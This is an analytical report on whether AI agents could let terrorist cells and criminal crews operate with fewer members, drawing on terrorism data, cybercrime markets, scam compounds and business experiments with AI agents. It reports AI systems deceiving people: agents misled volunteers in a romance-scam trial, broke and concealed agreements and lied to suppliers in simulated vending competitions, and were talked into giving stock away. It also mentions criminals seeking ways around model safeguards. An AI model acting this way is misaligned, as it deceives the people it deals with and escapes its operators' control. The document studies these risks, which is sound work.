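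British figures show the same pattern as START's, but only weakly. *Study analyzes differences among lone, pair and group terror attackers* (Kenyon and colleagues, 2024) covers 143 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. Of the lone attackers, 30 percent completed their plan, compared with 40 percent of those in pairs and 41 percent of those in groups. With only 44 lone attackers and 20 people in pairs, these differences could easily be due to chance, and a sample of convicted offenders omits anyone who died in the attack. Lone attackers were also more likely than those in groups to have a mental health issue (57 percent compared with 10 percent), broadly defined to include mental illness, neurodivergence and personality disorder.

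Al-Qaeda's record up to 2003 contradicts START's pattern. Helfstein and Wright (2011), in *Success Lethality and Cell Structure Across the Dimensions of Al Qaeda*, found that sympathisers outside the organisation formed smaller cells than the core organisation, averaging just over ten people per attack, and succeeded more often. The core's attacks caused far more casualties, but the core had training and resources as well as larger cells, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of size either.

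### What a larger effective size would change

The best-supported prediction is that a group would attack more often if AI did for it what new members have done, and total deaths should rise with the number of attacks. There is much less evidence that each attack would be deadlier. Clauset and Gleditsch did not find that larger groups' attacks were deadlier, and the studies that did find this compared groups that also differed in training, money or intent. It is unclear whether a larger share of plots would succeed, because the apparent advantage of larger groups largely disappears when researchers compare similar crimes.

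Even the prediction about frequency depends on AI labour being a substitute for people, but group members provide more than labour. Jensen and colleagues compared extremists who took steps towards violence with extremists who only made vague threats. Those who had radicalised in a clique were 5.5 times as likely to be in the violent category. This may be because friends strengthen each other's resolve, or because people who are already resolved seek out like-minded friends. If friends do strengthen resolve, a lone person with a capable agent would have the labour of a group without the pressure to go through with a plan.

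The prediction is also based on organisations that mostly had room to grow. Jihadist plots in the United States are typically tiny already. START (2017) reports that two-thirds of them involved one person and another sixth involved two. AI can hardly make such plots smaller, although it could make their organisers more capable. Many of these organisers would attempt only one attack anyway, so the factory comparison fits them badly.

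### Planners at a distance

Between 2014 and 2017, Islamic State changed how it organised attacks abroad, but its weapons stayed much the same. It had been training fighters in Syria and sending them home. According to *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, military pressure and tighter Turkish border security made that harder, so the group turned to planners who found and guided local recruits through encrypted messages. HSToday, a security news site, credits Thomas Hegghammer and Petter Nesser with first identifying this as a distinct type of plot, which they called "remote communication with directives" in 2015.

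A remote planner does some of what people fear an AI agent will do. He helps the attacker choose a plan and encourages him from a distance, but cannot be present. Analysts disagreed at the time about how much this help mattered. Seamus Hughes and Alexander Meleagrou-Hitchens called it a "game changer" in *The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (CTC Sentinel, 2017). They found that such planners had taken part in at least 8 of the 38 plots inspired by Islamic State in the United States over three years. Some set out a whole plan, but more often they offered encouragement, suggestions and introductions.

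The political scientist John Mueller replied in the same journal, in *The Cybercoaching of Terrorists* (2017), that only attackers had died in the American cases. The planners had little control over their recruits, many of whom were careless, incapable or troubled, and could not tell who else was in a plot. One planner introduced his recruit to a supposed accomplice who was an FBI informant. In another case, a man believed he led a cell of four, but the other three worked for the FBI. Mueller accepted that the method had been used more in Europe and that people had died there. But most of the deaths in Europe from 2014 to 2016 came from three attacks. Cells that Islamic State had trained and sent carried out two of them, and the third involved no known contact with the group.

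A later count supports Mueller. Dass (2024), in *Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning*, identified 57 plots that Islamic State directed remotely between 2014 and 2020, and 89 percent failed. Most of the successful ones used simple methods. Dass suggests that plots failed because police could intercept the messages and the group had too few experienced people on the ground. The true failure rate may be somewhat lower, because a foiled plot leaves investigators with phones and a suspect to question, while remote direction can be hard to prove when the attacker dies.

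Some remotely guided attacks were very deadly, but they had local support. An attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024 killed more than 130 people. The four attackers reportedly received directions through a messaging app, and Dass also describes links to a wider network in Dagestan, Turkey and Tajikistan. Remote operatives also directed the single gunman who attacked an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Eve. CTC Sentinel's *From the Editor* reports that a network of 50 people in the city, with access to at least half a million dollars, supported him. A dataset that counts attackers would record one person in this attack, although many others helped.

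These cases suggest that good remote advice does not replace people nearby who can obtain things, provide shelter and judge whether a recruit is reliable. An AI agent may do better than the planners in some respects, because it can work on a plan continuously and an airstrike cannot remove it. Remotely directed plots became much rarer after 2016, and Dass attributes part of the decline to the deaths of key planners. An agent may do worse in other respects, because Islamic State's planners could promise a recruit recognition from a movement he admired, and some recruits sought their blessing as well as their advice.

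Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, had thousands of members, including trained scientists, and a great deal of money, yet it killed far fewer people than its leaders intended. Its failure is evidence that organising capacity isn't enough when a plan depends on difficult technical work. An AI that only did more organising would have given a group in Aum's position more of what it already had. But one unusual cult can't show how common that limit is, and it is weak evidence about simpler attacks, for which a shortage of people or money might matter more.

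### Why plots fail

Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks help with organising would matter a great deal in conventional attacks. He writes in *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026) that "technical incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed terrorist attacks" and that better access to information can overcome both. He gives no figures for the claim, but if he is right, AI could remove one of the public's main protections.

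Jensen and colleagues examined 1,201 planned property crimes and violent plots in American records. Police foiled about half before the plotters could attempt anything, while just over 8 percent failed without police help because of a mistake, a faulty weapon or a change of target. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, studied 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years and concluded that ordinary police work and domestic intelligence had stopped most of them. European jihadist plots also fail mostly because security services intervene, and sometimes because the plotters make amateurish mistakes or change their minds, according to the University of Oslo's *Foiled plots*.

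Counting only the 8 percent of plots that failed through error or malfunction understates incompetence, though. Of the plots intended to cause mass casualties, 28 percent got as far as using a weapon, but only 9 percent killed or injured at least four people. The other 19 percent fell short of that. Adding the 8 percent brings the total to 27 percent, compared with 64 percent that police foiled. Some of the shortfall must be due to poor preparation, but a quick police response, a loss of nerve or luck could also explain it, and the data do not separate these.

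Incompetence can also lead police to intervene. Plotters who expressed threats had 79 percent lower odds of success than those who did not, and several of the recruits Mueller describes had drawn the FBI's attention by praising Islamic State online. These are failures of operational security rather than logistics, so an AI system that arranged travel and payments perfectly would not prevent them.

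START's finding about preparation is more relevant to logistics. Only 23 percent of plots with more than ten known preparatory acts succeeded, which suggests that complicated plans are fragile. But the number of known acts is partly a result of failure, because police who watch a plot for months before stopping it record more of what the plotters do. Where complexity did cause plots to fail, help with organising might let a group manage more steps, but it would not necessarily reduce the number of steps that somebody could notice.

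Brobst's comparisons do not isolate logistics either. He contrasts the San Bernardino attack, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of 2015, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. But Islamic State had trained and sent the Paris attackers, so they also had experience and an organisation behind them. In his other comparison, between the Boston and Oklahoma City bombings, he stresses access to information, which is mainly technical knowledge. Poor logistics plausibly causes some attacks to fail, but the available figures do not show that it is a major cause compared with detection.

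How police detect plots then matters more than how well the plotters organise. Jensen and colleagues recorded what first alerted police to the foiled mass-casualty plots. Community tips accounted for 33 percent, informants and undercover officers for 25 percent, relatives and friends for about 10 percent, and members who reported their fellow plotters for only 4 percent. The simple model of leaks, in which each member may give the secret away, therefore explains only a small share of these detections, although it could also cover members who talked carelessly to outsiders.

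A plotter who used AI instead of looking for helpers would avoid approaching an informant by mistake. Plots that involved recruiting have done poorly, and the presence of an informant lowered the odds of success by 93 percent, so this could be a real advantage. But some of those plots might never have advanced without the informant, so the figure probably exaggerates the benefit of avoiding one. Neighbours, relatives and bystanders, who together provided more of the first warnings than informants did, could still notice a plotter who worked alone.

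## What criminals gained by renting services from one another

Online criminals were short of people long before capable AI existed, and many made up for it by renting services from one another. A fraudster who could write a convincing email but could not run servers or launder money paid other criminals to do those jobs. This trade, called cybercrime-as-a-service, is a way to test the prediction that crews would then be limited by whatever they could not rent.

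### From selling tools to renting labour

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few skilled people built their own tools and carried out their own break-ins. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this changed as programmers began selling tools. Customers found the tools hard to use, so sellers also had to help set them up. Eventually sellers earned more by running the tools for customers and charging for the result. Customers then needed much less skill and fewer staff.

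*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) surveyed research on this economy and divided it into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell other criminals what they need to do so. Early spammers had to collect addresses, send the emails, build a shop, stock the goods, take payments and answer customers themselves. In a more recent example, a seller of counterfeit handbags buys fake social media accounts from one supplier, gets web hosting from others, and relies on a partner business to take payments and arrange delivery. The seller may use a dozen parties in such a scam without recruiting any of them as members.

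The partner business in that example is an affiliate programme. It pays outsiders, called affiliates, a commission of 30 to 50 percent on each sale to find customers, and it handles everything else. A programme may sign up thousands of affiliates, because those who sell nothing cost it almost nothing. Paying only for results also reduces the need for supervision, which eases the dilemma that Shapiro describes. One organisation selling pharmaceuticals through spam took in more than $65 million a year.

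Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, involves a similar division of labour. Developers write and update the software. Affiliates use it against victims and share the ransom with the developers. Access sellers break into networks and sell the access, so affiliates don't have to break in themselves. Money launderers turn the ransom into money the others can spend. Somebody also has to deal with the victims, many of whom have never paid in cryptocurrency. A crew of three or four can therefore carry out an attack that depends on the work of many more people.

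Renting services let a crew do the work of a larger one, but it didn't reduce the amount of human work, because the same people did it for a different employer. An AI agent could replace some of those people, so in principle it could change more than renting did. But an agent may lack the experience and contacts that a hired specialist brings.

### How much was for sale

Thomas and colleagues found almost every part of a scam for sale, but left open how many criminals were buying. *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) measured this trade using data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017. It started from the economics of when firms make something themselves and when they buy it. Buying from strangers works well for standard goods, where one supplier is as good as another, but badly when the job is specific to one buyer or needs long cooperation,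 because each side can lose a lot if the other lets it down. Anonymous markets, where most purchases are one-off, should therefore have suited the sale of standard parts of cybercrime.

The researchers broke eight known criminal business models into 13 components and looked for each component among about 44,000 listings. About a third of the listings offered something that another criminal could use in business. The researchers estimated revenue by counting each buyer's review as a sale, so their figures are probably too low.

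| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cashing out, including stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,000 |
| Websites and related services | 664 | $286,000 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | $97,000 |
| Malicious software, general | 310 | $58,000 |
| Networks of infected computers | 125 | $47,000 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 |
| Customer support | None found | – |

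Cashing out brought in about 93 percent of the business revenue, and the best-selling items in that category were credit card details, which are closer to supplies than to labour. Trade between criminals came to just over $8 million in six years, while van Wegberg and colleagues cite an FBI figure of more than $1 billion for ransomware in 2016 alone. If anyone could have bought the parts and assembled a ransomware business, profits on that scale should have attracted newcomers and made the trade in parts grow quickly. That trade grew only modestly, and the researchers concluded that some critical parts were still hard to outsource.

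Affiliate programmes, subscriptions and invitation-only forums mostly operated outside these markets, so the $8 million covers only what strangers bought from one another. Services that needed continuing coordination between criminals were scarce in these markets, and the researchers found no customer support even when they searched for it by name. In a ransomware scheme, customer support means guiding confused victims through the payment. Lawful companies now use chatbots for much of their customer support, so AI might supply labour that these markets did not.

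### Trust and reputation

Thomas and colleagues describe how criminals protected themselves from suppliers who cheat. Forums appointed trusted reviewers to test new products, and some interviewed applicants and asked for references or proof of past crimes. Market operators held the buyer's payment until the goods arrived, and published reviews. Many crews shared this organisation, so none had to build it alone. Renting thus moved some management work into the market. A newcomer could skip hiring and supervising a specialist, but still had to persuade strangers to deal with him.

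A seller's reputation could matter more than the quality of the service. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines sellers who disguise malicious software so that security programs miss it, and finds that a technically poor service can still succeed if it is priced well and buyers trust the seller. An AI system that improved the product would not give a new seller a reputation. AI might make reputations harder to judge, though, if it let anyone produce a professional-looking service.

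Renting also gave crews new weaknesses. Police officers have posed as vetted criminals and have sometimes taken over entire forums to collect evidence. Losing a shared supplier can also disrupt many customers at once. Sellers of fake antivirus software took more than $130 million between 2008 and 2010, then stopped abruptly in 2011 after banks, police and researchers froze their payments and dismantled the network of infected computers that spread the software. Ransomware soon took its place. The market as a whole has been harder to damage than any one business in it. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* cites an eleven-year study of one forum that found supply and demand stayed stable even after police closed major marketplaces.

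Small-scale fraud still requires someone to connect its many stages, even if each one is for sale. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the forum Dread, divides the business into six linked stages, including finding data, obtaining identities and extracting the money.

### Conti's payroll and the problem of boring work

The ransomware group Conti kept much of its organising in-house. In February 2022, after the group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked tens of thousands of its internal chat messages. The messages show that Conti had dozens of salaried staff, and at times more than a hundred, with managers, recruiters, regular paydays and separate teams for jobs such as programming and testing. American authorities believed it paid the people who carried out its attacks a wage instead of the usual share of the ransom.

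This fits the economic theory that van Wegberg and colleagues used, which predicts that criminals will hire people for complicated, changing work and rent services for standard work. It also suggests that three people could not have run an operation of Conti's size by renting services. But Conti was unusually large, and a smaller crew might have managed without a personnel department. The leak illustrates Shapiro's dilemma, since managing so many people by chat created a record that one hostile reader could publish.

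The criminologist Ben Collier and colleagues argued in 2020 that criminal services depend on tedious maintenance, such as keeping servers running and answering customers, and that people tire of it and leave. A later study by Hughes and colleagues cites earlier findings that the move to services left many workers bored, underpaid and overworked. It also identifies administration, customer management and cashing out as the work that a criminal business must automate to grow. AI agents don't get bored or need wages, so the effects of AI should appear early in this kind of work.

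### What criminals say about AI

Hughes and colleagues looked for that effect in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They collected 97,895 AI-related discussions dated November 2022 to December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and read 3,203 closely. They later extended the collection to July 2026.

They compared what they read on the forums with two imagined futures. In one, a person can buy a "crime-gang-in-a-box", a set of AI agents that runs a criminal service with little human help. In the other, which they call vibercrime, criminals use AI for programming and routine tasks while their businesses stay much the same. The forums were closer to vibercrime. Beginners gained little, because they could already get ready-made programs cheaply or free, and those who could not program did not know how to correct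 the AI's mistakes. Experienced programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary software.

AI made more difference to bulk work. Members used it to run fake social media accounts, fill websites with text to attract advertising money, and write to romance scam targets. Criminals had already automated much of this work. Until the end of 2025, the researchers found almost no discussion of agents handling the logistics of cybercrime, such as administering servers or cashing out. In the first half of 2026 they found some, mostly about dull administrative tasks and bots.

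Safeguards on mainstream AI models slowed adoption. After late 2024, members complained that ways around them were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. The open-weight models they used instead were slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even safeguards people can get around add enough cost and trouble to discourage large-scale use.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, and successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet. It would also miss most of the intrusions run with AI agents that AI companies have reported. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming the business, somebody would be selling AI services or guides to other criminals, as happened with earlier tools. That argument is weaker for AI, because criminals who can get what they need from an ordinary subscription do not need a criminal supplier. When forum members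 asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use a lawful company's agent. The absence of a market is therefore only moderate evidence that few criminals use agents. The data also end before the agent teams of September 2026.

Forecasts go further than the forum evidence. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in its 2025 assessment of organised crime that autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. In *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, Koch (2026) expects criminals to be selling packaged agents for multi-step attacks within about three years. He bases this on other organisations' reports rather than his own data.

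### Romance scams

The most detailed evidence about replacing criminal labour comes from romance-baiting scams, which use a great deal of it. In these scams, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text message for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run the scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five scam victims.

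The researchers divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In Hook, workers contact many people and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. In Line, workers build trust through daily conversation, following scripts and an invented life story. In Sinker, senior staff take over and extract the money. The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87 percent of its staff worked on Hook and Line. The other 13 percent handled Sinker, management, money laundering and technology.

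From this they conclude that 87 percent of scam labour is routine conversation that AI could easily take over. The figure describes how one division allocated its staff and doesn't measure what AI has replaced, and other compounds may differ. If AI did all the work of Hook and Line, the division could reach the same number of victims with about 39 people, close to the size of a small group. It would also have far fewer workers to recruit, house and guard. But if AI found ten times as many promising victims, Sinker would become the bottleneck, because those 39 people could not handle them all.

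Starting in late 2024, the researchers asked about AI in 34 interviews. All 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Fewer than 35 percent described trials of more automated methods, such as having one worker use AI to talk to several victims at once. Nobody reported a scam in which AI handled the whole Line stage. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. They also said that syndicates left the Sinker stage to their most skilled people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

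### The trial of AI against people

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether AI could do the work of Line. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent, but the volunteers believed both were people. The agent used two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, along with software the researchers added to help it remember earlier conversations and text like a person. Both partners used made-up identities and followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' methods. On the last day, each tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

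Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. About 46 percent of them installed the AI's app, and 18 percent installed the human partner's. Participants also gave the AI higher scores on trust questionnaires (p = 0.007, so a difference this large would be unlikely if they trusted both partners equally), and most sent it between 70 and 80 percent of their messages. They described the AI as attentive and a good listener. A few suspected it at some point, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one, probably because they then reinterpreted its oddities.

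The result shows that a 2025 agent could keep up a deception for a week and gain people's trust, but not that AI is better at this than criminals are. The human partners were recruits from a university with six hours of training, and the researchers acknowledge that experienced scammers would probably do better. With 22 volunteers, the difference in installations comes down to about six people, and the two partners recommended different apps for different reasons, which could explain part of the gap. Installing a free app is also much easier to agree to than investing one's savings. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day, the trial could not test whether AI would keep the attention of a stranger who was free to stop replying. However, the models are now old, and a newer agent might well widen the gap.

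The researchers also tested three content filters on 250 romance-baiting conversations that they had generated with AI. The filters flagged only a few remarks, all of them innocent, because nearly everything in the first two stages looks like ordinary friendliness. This makes the forum study less reassuring about safeguards. Restrictions may hinder someone who asks for malicious software, but there is little for them to detect in a request for a kind reply to a lonely person.

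### Cheaper labour in a crowded market

Gressel and colleagues expect these scams to become fully automated as prices fall and police put more pressure on the compounds. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. They disagree less than it seems, because Gressel's team studied whether AI could do a scammer's work, while Hughes's team studied whether it has changed what criminals earn and how they organise, and labour can become much cheaper without making anyone rich.

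AI gives every competitor the same help. Forum members who made money from advertising on low-quality websites used AI to produce more pages because each page was earning less, and the extra pages threatened to push earnings down further. In 2026 many members announced that they had finished software with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Romance scammers reported that potential victims had become more suspicious of automated messages and that some now got their companionship from chatbots. Some scammers responded by offering fewer, more personal conversations at a higher price, which brought back some of the human work that AI was supposed to save.

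Another reason is that groups had to pay for more than conversation. A forum member discussing a successful AI-generated influencer guessed that if 5,000 people tried to copy it, 4,995 would fail, because the company behind it had spent heavily on advertising and fake followers. Large syndicates have that kind of money, as well as laundering networks and protection from local officials, so they may gain more from cheap AI labour than a crew of five, even though the crew had a greater shortage of people to begin with.

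Crowding hurts criminals more than it protects the public. If scammers send twice as many messages and each message earns half as much, their income stays the same, but more people have to deal with attempts to defraud them. Competition would also do little to restrain a group that wants to cause harm rather than make money, because its reason to attack does not depend on whether other groups have the same software. Such a group seems more likely to be limited by its need for trustworthy suppliers who trust it in return, and for skilled people to carry out the few steps where a mistake would ruin the plan. These limits remained when criminals could rent almost everything else.

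## Whether AI replaces teammates in lawful work

Criminals who rented services still needed skilled people for the hardest steps. The best way to measure how far AI can replace such people is to give it to some groups at random and withhold it from others, which researchers can do in lawful workplaces.

### One person with AI and two without

Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, tested this at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. Between May and July 2024 they ran one-day online workshops in which employees proposed solutions to real problems in their own business units. The analysis covers 791 people. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, as the company normally does when it starts on a new product. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs received an AI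 tool built on GPT-4, an hour's training and a list of recommended prompts. Expert judges scored each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced.

| Who wrote the proposal | Proposals | Average quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | – |
| Two people without AI | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 standard deviations |
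| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely the scores vary. If they follow a bell curve, the average proposal from one person with AI was better than about 64 percent of those from people working alone without it, and the average proposal from a pair without AI was better than about 60 percent. The difference between the pairs and the people with AI is small enough to be due to chance, so on this task a person with AI had an effective size of about two. The experiment had no teams of three, so it cannot show whether the true figure was higher. People with AI also took 12 to 16 percent less time, according to IADS's *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a summary for retailers of an earlier version of the study.

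The last row of the table matters more for covert groups. A second person improved the average proposal by 0.24 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. If that holds elsewhere, a group that already uses AI has less reason to risk adding another member. Fishman's argument that groups will shrink is missing this step. But the estimates are imprecise, so a second person might still have helped nearly as much with AI as without it.

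AI helped partly by supplying knowledge the missing colleague would have had. Technical staff working without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups wrote more balanced proposals when they used it. The gain came mainly from better ideas, and AI did little to help people choose the best of them. Participants only had to write a proposal, however, not order a part, find a factory or persuade a shop to stock the product.

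An earlier laboratory experiment with 122 teams of three to five people, *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), also found that AI improved teams' work. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite another laboratory study in which adding an AI that was better than people at the task made the team perform worse, because trust fell and coordination broke down.

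### Calculating an effective size

The largest experiment of this kind measured output as well as quality, which makes it possible to calculate an effective size. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025, updated October 2026), Ju and Aral asked 2,234 people to make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o, without being told which. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate pictures, as a human partner could, but only people could submit a finished ad.

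Pairs of people submitted 7.62 ads on average, and one person with an agent submitted 5.78. The calculation takes three steps:

1. Two people working for 40 minutes put in 80 person-minutes. Dividing by 7.62 ads gives about 10.5 person-minutes per ad.
2. At that rate, 5.78 ads represent about 61 person-minutes of work.
3. The person with the agent did this in 40 minutes, and 61 divided by 40 is about 1.5.

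One person with the agent therefore had an effective size of 1.5, which Ju and Aral report as 50 percent more ads per worker.

The figure depends on the rate in the first step, which comes from people working in pairs. Pairs spend time discussing, and in this experiment both partners had to confirm each ad before submitting it. Nobody worked alone without AI, so Ju and Aral could not separate the agent's contribution from the time saved by not having a colleague. If a person alone would have made five ads, the effective size falls to about 1.2, and if only three, it rises to 1.9.

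The figure also leaves out an advantage of the agent. The researchers excluded the 14 percent of human pairs in which one partner dropped out or ran out of time, but an employer or a gang leader would have to deal with such failures.

The answer also depends on quality. On a seven-point scale, judges rated the text of ads made with the agent 0.32 points higher than that of ads made by two people, and the pictures 0.14 points lower. For a job that involved only choosing pictures, an estimate of 1.5 would be too high. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times, and found no overall difference in how the two kinds performed. The ads made with the agent also resembled one another more, which would matter to a customer who wanted many different ideas.

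Five people with five agents would not necessarily do the work of seven and a half, because they would have to coordinate with each other, and the experiment tested only one person with one agent. Both this experiment and the one at Procter & Gamble used models from 2024. The figure for writing ads would probably be higher with current models, but the most recent evidence on purchasing and dealing with suppliers is much less favorable to AI.

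### Agents that run a business

Running a shop depends heavily on logistics. In Vending-Bench 2, a test built by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money the agent has at the end.

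Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved the highest average balance in tests published that summer, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The ratio of the model's balance to the human estimate is 0.18, compared with 1.5 for making ads. This ratio is not a true effective size, because profit does not measure labour and the human figure is an estimate, but it shows that a result from one task can be a very poor guide to another. Newer models have come out since August and may score higher.

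Real businesses have been harder still for AI agents to run. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent run a small vending business. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the agent could research suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock. It still lost money in the first phase, through accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers learned to exploit. Results improved in the second phase, but a newer model, better tools, revised instructions and additional roles were all introduced together, so nobody knows which helped. Andon Labs also put agents in charge of seven office vending machines. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made every business decision but could pay the company's staff to restock the machines.

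In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to testing agents in businesses with human staff. One agent, based on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm in April with a budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that it arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. When restocking, it ordered too much bread on some days and missed the order deadline on others, and it bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May the café had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. An Andon Labs employee blamed the agent's limited memory, which made it lose track of old orders once they no longer fit into the text it could process at one time.

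An agent based on Claude has run a shop in San Francisco since the spring with similar results. By September it had $60,000 left of its $100,000, and the shop's sales did not cover the cost of running the AI, according to an SFGate reporter who visited and is quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agent kept track of deliveries and wrote to suppliers, while people did the physical work and approved its decisions. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to pick it up. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had forgotten the staff policy it had written when it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

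Neither business had a human-run equivalent with the same budget for comparison, new shops often lose money, and the café's spending included set-up costs. Still, these cases give some reason to doubt that agents will excel at the tedious maintenance that drives people out of criminal services. Agents don't get bored with repetitive tasks, but they may forget what they have already done, such as ordering bread. The café case suggests that agents are better at one-off arrangements than at months of upkeep, which requires a reliable record of what has happened.

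Finding customers from scratch seems harder than either. Build Fast with AI (2026) describes a trial in which Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models a computer, a bank account with $300 and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None of them earned anything. Running the models cost $2,833, or about $135 a day for each one, and they spent another $360 on purchases. A person starting a business might also have earned nothing in three days, but adding more such agents would have raised costs without bringing in revenue.

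### When more agents help

Extra agents bring modest gains on well-defined work. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 out of 100 by itself and 91.9 with helper agents, so the helpers recovered over a quarter of the points it missed alone. Zhang also found that helpers added a few percentage points, sometimes at several times the cost.

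The team of 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem had far more work to share out and a way to check it. Suppose, for illustration, that each handover between agents has a 1 percent chance of introducing an error that ruins the result. A job with 100 handovers would then succeed only 37 percent of the time, but a check that caught nine errors in ten would raise that to 90 percent. More agents usually mean more handovers, so a team without good checks can do worse than a single agent even if every member is competent.

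A purchase is much harder to check than a proof, because an order for 6,000 napkins looks valid if the price and the address are right. One remedy is to have a second agent supervise the first. In an experiment at the *Wall Street Journal*, one agent ran a vending kiosk in the newsroom and another acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined by orders for a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Reporters had also persuaded the kiosk agent to give away its stock. Two agents built on similar models may share weaknesses, so an argument that persuades the kiosk agent may also persuade its supervisor. The models in that test are now old, and a newer pair might resist better.

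Agents working for different owners may also break their agreements with one another. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines on the same simulated street and let them email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, Vending Times reports. Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, which cites TechCrunch. Opus 5 abandoned one deal and didn't tell its partner for a week. It also falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere.

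Such behaviour varies between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model as a step back towards deception. Bluffing may help an agent that deals with a supplier only once. Sellers in the criminal markets described earlier depended on their reputations, so bluffing could lose them more than it gained. Automating the emails between two crews would not remove the mistrust that makes such alliances difficult, either.

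### What carries over to a covert group

The results of the office experiments apply best to desk work that is much the same whoever does it. Writing a budget or a schedule takes about as long for a crime as for a conference, so a covert group could expect to save a similar amount of time unless safeguards stop it.

Secrecy could push a group to replace people with AI even where the AI does the job less well. One person with an agent made 76 percent as many ads as two people did. A lawful firm that wanted the other 24 percent would hire the second person, but a leader who feared informers might accept the lower output.

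Purchasing carries over to covert groups much less. The businesses that Andon Labs set up had leases, permits, a corporate credit card and accounts with wholesalers, all of which require a legal identity. They could also advertise openly for staff. A covert group's agent could write to a wholesaler just as well, but nobody could safely sign the contract or sue if the goods failed to arrive. Stein lists payments among the areas where high-stakes agent tools are growing fast, but such tools do not supply a legal identity.

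Mistakes are also more dangerous for a covert group. The café could write off 3,000 gloves as a bad purchase. A group in hiding would have to worry about who had noticed the order, and it could not ask an outside company's staff to sort out the problem. Ju and Aral expect their results to apply less to high-stakes decisions in which errors are expensive and irreversible. A person could check everything the agent does, but then that person's time would limit how much the group can do.

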